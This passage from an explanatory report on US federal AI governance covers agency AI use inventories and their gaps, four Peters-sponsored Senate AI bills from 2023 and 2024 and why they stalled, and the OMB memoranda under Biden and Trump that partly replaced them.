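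Agencies also decide for themselves what counts as high-impact. They judged that 110 of their listed uses were not high-impact, although OMB's rules presume that they are. Many argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that this test could be a loophole, because AI often informs a human decision and it can be hard to say how much it contributed. Brookings matched just over 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the higher-risk category, including nine Justice Department uses in law enforcement.

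In 2023, Peters cited a biased audit algorithm at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as a reason to require AI inventories. GAO found in March 2026 that the agency had 126 active AI uses, including those still in development. The IRS did not have to publish 65 of them because they were either too sensitive or exempt research. More than a quarter of the inventory entries did not explain how the AI would benefit the agency. GAO also identified several AI tools for building criminal cases that were missing even from the internal list, so taxpayers could not rely on the inventory to learn whether an algorithm had played a part in an investigation.

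The Small Business Administration did worse, publishing its first inventory in March 2026, more than three years after the act passed. Officials told GAO that they could not determine why the agency had not published one before, and pointed to missing documents and staff turnover. The agency had paused nearly all its AI use a year earlier while it reviewed its policies. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses and a board to govern AI.

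The law allows other gaps in the inventories. The Justice Department listed 315 AI uses for 2025 but acknowledged that its inventory was incomplete because it had withheld restricted information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The combined list also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

Journalists and researchers can still use the inventories to find systems that the public would otherwise know nothing about, and GAO can check an agency's list against what its staff say they use. The inventories are much less reliable for measuring growth, because reporting rules change and some agencies do not give each use a permanent identifying number. An agency may also use systems that are missing from its list.

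The legal requirement to keep inventories also expires in early 2028. Unless Congress renews it, they will then depend on Trump's 2020 executive order and OMB's memoranda, and a president could end the inventories without a vote in Congress.

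## The bills of 2023 and 2024 that did not become law

Between May 2023 and July 2024, the committee approved four more of Peters' AI bills, each with at least one Republican co-author, but none became law. The laws of 2022 had mostly required agencies to train purchasing staff and list their AI systems. The new bills would have required agencies to notify people of automated decisions about them and allow appeals, and to test risky systems before using them.

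| Bill | Republican co-author | Main purpose | Committee vote | Committee Republicans in favor, out of 7 | Reached the Senate calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Training Act | Braun | Yearly AI training for federal managers | 9–1, May 17, 2023 | 3 | November 2, 2023 |
| TAG Act | Braun, Lankford | Notice and appeal for automated decisions | 10–1, June 14, 2023 | 6 | August 22, 2023 |
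| AI LEAD Act | Cornyn | Chief AI officers and agency AI strategies | 10–2, July 26, 2023 | At least 2 | September 10, 2024 |
| PREPARED for AI Act | Tillis | Risk checks before buying and using AI | 8–3, July 31, 2024 | 0 | December 16, 2024 |

The Republican figures include absent senators who recorded a position by proxy, although proxy votes do not count toward the result. The figure for the AI LEAD Act is a minimum, because the majority side could have cast at most eight of the ten votes in favor.

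### Training for managers

The AI Leadership Training Act would have extended AI training from federal employees who buy technology to supervisors and managers. The Office of Personnel Management would have offered yearly training on what AI can do, its risks and ethics, and the rules for buying, testing and auditing it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost $10 million through 2028.

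Peters tried to win Paul's support for this bill by negotiating with him and adding lessons on AI's use in censorship and surveillance, and on its risks to constitutional protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. The bill would also have let Congress ask who had written any part of the training, with an answer due within 14 days. Paul then proposed that GAO review all censorship and surveillance activities at the Department of Homeland Security. According to the committee's report, *AI Leadership Training Act* (2023), members rejected his proposal nine to six, and Paul cast the only counted vote against the bill.

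### How the TAG Act would have worked for one person

Suppose a man applies for a disability benefit on a federal agency's website, the agency's software gives him a low score, and an official refuses the benefit largely because of that score. The U.S. Senate's *Transparent Automated Governance Act* (2023) sets out what the agency would have to do for him.

If the software dealt with applicants directly, for instance by asking them questions, the agency would have had to tell them in plain language, while they were using it, that they were dealing with an automated system. If the agency refused them the benefit, it would also have had to tell them that an automated system helped make the decision. The bill left the contents of both notices to OMB, so it did not guarantee that applicants would learn their scores or how the software calculated them.

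Under the bill, people could appeal if they were "harmed as a direct result" of the use of the software, which could be hard to prove if they knew only that the agency had used it. The committee's report, *Transparent Automated Governance Act* (2023), describes a more generous test, under which people could appeal if they believed the decision was wrong. OMB would have had to resolve the difference in its guidance.

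A human working for the agency or on its behalf would then review the decision independently of the automated process. In this case, the reviewer would judge the man's application and medical evidence without relying on the score. The bill did not set a deadline for the review or list what the reviewer had to consider. It also called for a human review only "as appropriate", which left agencies some room to refuse one.

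The bill applied whenever an automated system would "substantially influence" a decision about someone's benefits, job, housing, immigration status or other important interests, a wider test than the "principal basis" one in OMB's later rules. It also covered ordinary statistical scoring, even when done on paper.

The bill would have done less for people dealing with state governments, because it covered decisions by federal agencies or by others acting for them. The committee's report cites the state algorithms for Medicaid disability benefits that Peters had raised in May 2023, and adds that officials in at least one state told applicants the formula was a "trade secret". But the bill probably would not have reached most decisions by a state Medicaid office. It better fits another of the report's examples, a face recognition app that U.S. Customs and Border Protection required migrants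 to use to apply for asylum at the Mexican border. The app failed to register many people with darker skin.

OMB would have had about nine months from enactment to write the guidance, and agencies about nine more to comply. Agencies would have had to follow the guidance only where doing so did not require a new regulation, so an agency whose appeals process was already fixed by regulation might not have had to change it. CBO expected the bill to cost less than $500,000 because it thought existing orders and memoranda would satisfy most of the bill's requirements.

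### Chief AI officers and Paul's objections

The version of the AI LEAD Act that the committee approved would have required every agency head to name a chief AI officer within 45 days. The officer would sort the agency's AI uses by risk, identify uses the agency should avoid and check systems already in operation for harm. Every agency would also write an AI strategy. The 24 largest agencies would set up boards of senior officials, and their chief AI officers would sit on a council led by OMB's director.

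The committee's rewrite, printed beside the original in the U.S. Senate's *AI Leadership To Enable Accountable Deployment Act* (2024), strengthened the council and weakened the boards. The original council mainly coordinated agencies and shared advice. The new one would also check that agencies followed government-wide rules, and could recommend limits on what AI they bought and used. The boards changed from "governance" boards to "coordination" boards, and the list of officials who had to sit on them became optional. The rewrite also called for a GAO study of which jobs AI might displace in government and the wider economy. Of all the provisions in the four bills, this came closest to addressing Peters' concern about workers.

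Paul objected to the bill at the July 2023 meeting, arguing that agencies should not get new money to create the positions, according to MeriTalk, a trade news site. He also objected on free speech grounds, predicting that President Biden would appoint "the same people who think it's OK to take down constitutionally protected speech", according to The Washington Times (2023). Paul proposed an amendment that would have made agencies use existing funds, required yearly training for the officers on the dangers of censorship and surveillance, and ended the program after two years unless Congress renewed it.

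Peters replied that two years was too short. He had already worked with other members to cut the bill's lifetime from ten years to just over five. He was willing to work on the training, but the committee rejected the amendment and sent the Senate a bill without the training.

The committee's version partly met the objection about money. The original bill let agencies "hire or designate" an officer, while the new version used only "designate" and gave preference to people who already worked at the agency full time. On censorship, the bill gave the officers no power over what people or companies published online, but some agencies monitor social media, and an officer could have had a say in the AI tools they used for it.

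### PREPARED, the broadest of the four bills

The PREPARED for AI Act would have combined much of this, creating chief AI officers and adding rules for each stage of buying and using AI. In arguing for the bill, the committee drew partly on work by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, which had found that agencies relied on vendors' systems to make important policy decisions without understanding how the systems reached those decisions.

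An agency that wanted software to flag suspicious benefit claims, for example, would first have to assess the risks. It would weigh the benefits against the possible harm, decide whether it needed a closer study of privacy or civil rights, and consult affected people where appropriate. The use would count as high risk if officials were likely to base decisions about people's rights, safety or access to important services mainly on the software's output.

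The contract for a high-risk system would then have to require the vendor to report harmful failures and to keep non-public government data separate from other data and not use it to improve commercial products without permission. The vendor would also have to describe the system's data, testing and known limits. These disclosures were the closest the bill came to regulating AI developers.

Before using the software, the agency would have had to test it in real conditions, decide when a human must be involved and train staff to recognize when to override it. It would also have had to keep monitoring the system afterward. Agencies would have had 270 days to bring systems already in use into compliance, a requirement that would have restored much of the duty the committee cut from the Advancing American AI Act in 2021. The U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024), as Peters introduced it,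 would have let agency heads waive some of these steps for a particular use on national security grounds if they told Congress within 15 days.

The bill would also have banned using AI to read emotions from faces, to score people's trustworthiness from their social behavior, or to sort people by race, religion or other sensitive traits based on their biometric data and then act against them.

To make buying easier, the bill would have created two pilot programs. One would have let agencies buy commercial technology in stages. A company would have had up to a year to show that its idea could work and another year to try it on a small scale before the agency paid for the full version. Each contract was limited to $25 million. The other pilot would have funded research and prototypes, with a limit of $10 million. CBO estimated that the bill would cost $86 million over five years, with $77 million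 for the pilots and $9 million for the safeguards, reports and new policies. The estimate did not include what vendors would spend on compliance.

At the July 2024 meeting, Peters offered a rewritten version of the *PREPARED for AI Act* that required less of agencies and vendors in several places.

| | As introduced | Peters' rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Independent regulators | Covered | Exempt |
| Risk categories | Unacceptable, high, medium, low | Focus on high risk |
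| AI governance boards | At every agency | At large agencies |
| Contract terms on stopping a risky system | Agency has the right to suspend use | Agency "may consider" suspending use |
| After a harmful failure | Vendor must act immediately | Agency must act, in consultation with the vendor |
| OMB's role | Ensure compliance within a year | "Facilitate" implementation |
| OMB's guidance on impact assessments | Due in 90 days | Due in a year |

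The exemption for independent regulators fits badly with the committee's argument. Its report, *PREPARED for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), describes a mortgage algorithm that turned down applicants of color whose backgrounds were similar to those of white applicants. It criticizes the fact that the Federal Housing Finance Agency could not see how the system scored people. Federal law lists that agency as an independent regulator, so the rewritten bill would not have applied to it.

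The rewrite strengthened the bill by adding minimum cybersecurity standards and requiring vendors to use the latest version of a federal framework for managing AI risk. It also explicitly listed AI hallucinations and algorithmic bias as possible causes of harm that vendors and agencies would have to report. Other changes aimed to reduce the burden on vendors, including steps to help small businesses compete and a study of which AI uses carried so little risk that agencies could adopt them faster.

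These concessions did not win over any Republican on the committee. Lankford, who had co-written the TAG Act a year earlier, voted no along with Paul and Rick Scott of Florida, and the other four Republicans registered their opposition by proxy. The committee's report does not explain their votes. One possible reason is that PREPARED would have controlled far more of an agency's work than the TAG Act's notices and appeals. Another is that the original text required agencies to follow the principles of Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Republicans promised to repeal in their July 2024 platform. Peters' rewrite dropped that requirement, but the bill still resembled what Biden's OMB was already requiring.

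### Why the bills stalled

The official record shows where the bills stopped but gives no reason, so any explanation is partly inference. The Lobby News' tracker page *S. 1564* lists no action on the training bill after it reached the Senate calendar, and the site's pages for the *AI LEAD Act* and *PREPARED for AI Act* end at the same point.

Paul's opposition is probably the most important reason these bills did not become law. He opposed all four in committee, where Peters could outvote him, but on the Senate floor his objection alone could block unanimous consent.

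Congress passed two defense authorization acts while the bills were pending, and neither included them. Before adding an outside bill, negotiators usually want the leaders of the responsible committee to agree. Peters had Portman's agreement for the Advancing American AI Act but not Paul's for these bills.

The committee was also slow to file its report on the AI LEAD Act. It took more than 13 months, even though CBO had sent its cost estimate three weeks after the vote, according to the listing for CBO's *S. 2293, AI Leadership To Enable Accountable Deployment Act* (2023). The delay left less than four months to pass the bill. But late reports do not explain why the TAG Act failed, since it sat on the calendar for 16 months, and the Advancing American AI Act became law despite an even later report.

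GovInfo's index entry for the *AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment (AI LEAD) Act* lists a House version, H.R. 8756, under June 14, 2024, eleven months after Peters introduced the Senate bill.

Supporters also had less reason by then to use scarce floor time on the bills, because Biden had already ordered much of what they contained.

### What presidents ordered without the bills

Biden's October 2023 order required OMB to have agencies appoint chief AI officers and adopt safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety. OMB's March 2024 memorandum gave every agency 60 days to name an officer and required large agencies to set up governance boards. The main structure proposed in the AI LEAD Act was therefore in place before the committee filed its report on the bill.

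The memorandum also covered much of what the TAG Act would have required. When AI contributed to a decision against someone, the agency had to tell that person and, where practicable, offer human review and a remedy. In September 2024, a second memorandum set rules for how agencies buy AI, including limits on vendors using government data to train their commercial products.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and in April 2025 OMB replaced both memoranda but kept much of the system. Agencies still need chief AI officers, and large ones need governance boards. Agencies must still test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact and monitor it, and must give people affected by its decisions access to human review and appeal where appropriate. The new purchasing memorandum also restricts how vendors can use government data.

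But OMB's 2025 list of minimum safeguards omits the 2024 memorandum's requirement that agencies notify people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. This also weakens the right to appeal, because people who do not know that an agency used AI are unlikely to challenge its role in the decision.

The TAG Act would have made that change much harder, because OMB would have needed a new law to drop notice altogether, though it could still have decided the wording of the notices and exempted some systems. The bill would also have required GAO to check regularly whether agencies were complying. The PREPARED for AI Act would have put purchasing rules into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government contracts, which is harder to change than a memorandum. It would also have had GAO check every year whether agencies were classifying their AI uses correctly, since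 misclassification is one of the main weaknesses of the current inventories.

The AI LEAD Act would probably have made less difference so far, since both administrations chose to have chief AI officers. Its main value would have been to stop a future president from abolishing the position, but only until the law expired after about five years.

### Attempts to revive the bills

Parts of the bills have returned in the House. The June 2025 proposal to extend the AI Training Act to supervisors and managers reuses the central idea of the AI Leadership Training Act. In April 2026, the office of Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, published a much larger AI bill, which includes a section with the AI LEAD Act's full name (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, says that what appears to be the same bill would use a council of chief AI officers to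 monitor the government's AI systems and ban unsafe uses.

A different AI LEAD Act is before the Senate. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in September 2025, and wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* page shows that it went to the Judiciary Committee. It is about the legal liability of AI companies, not how agencies manage AI.
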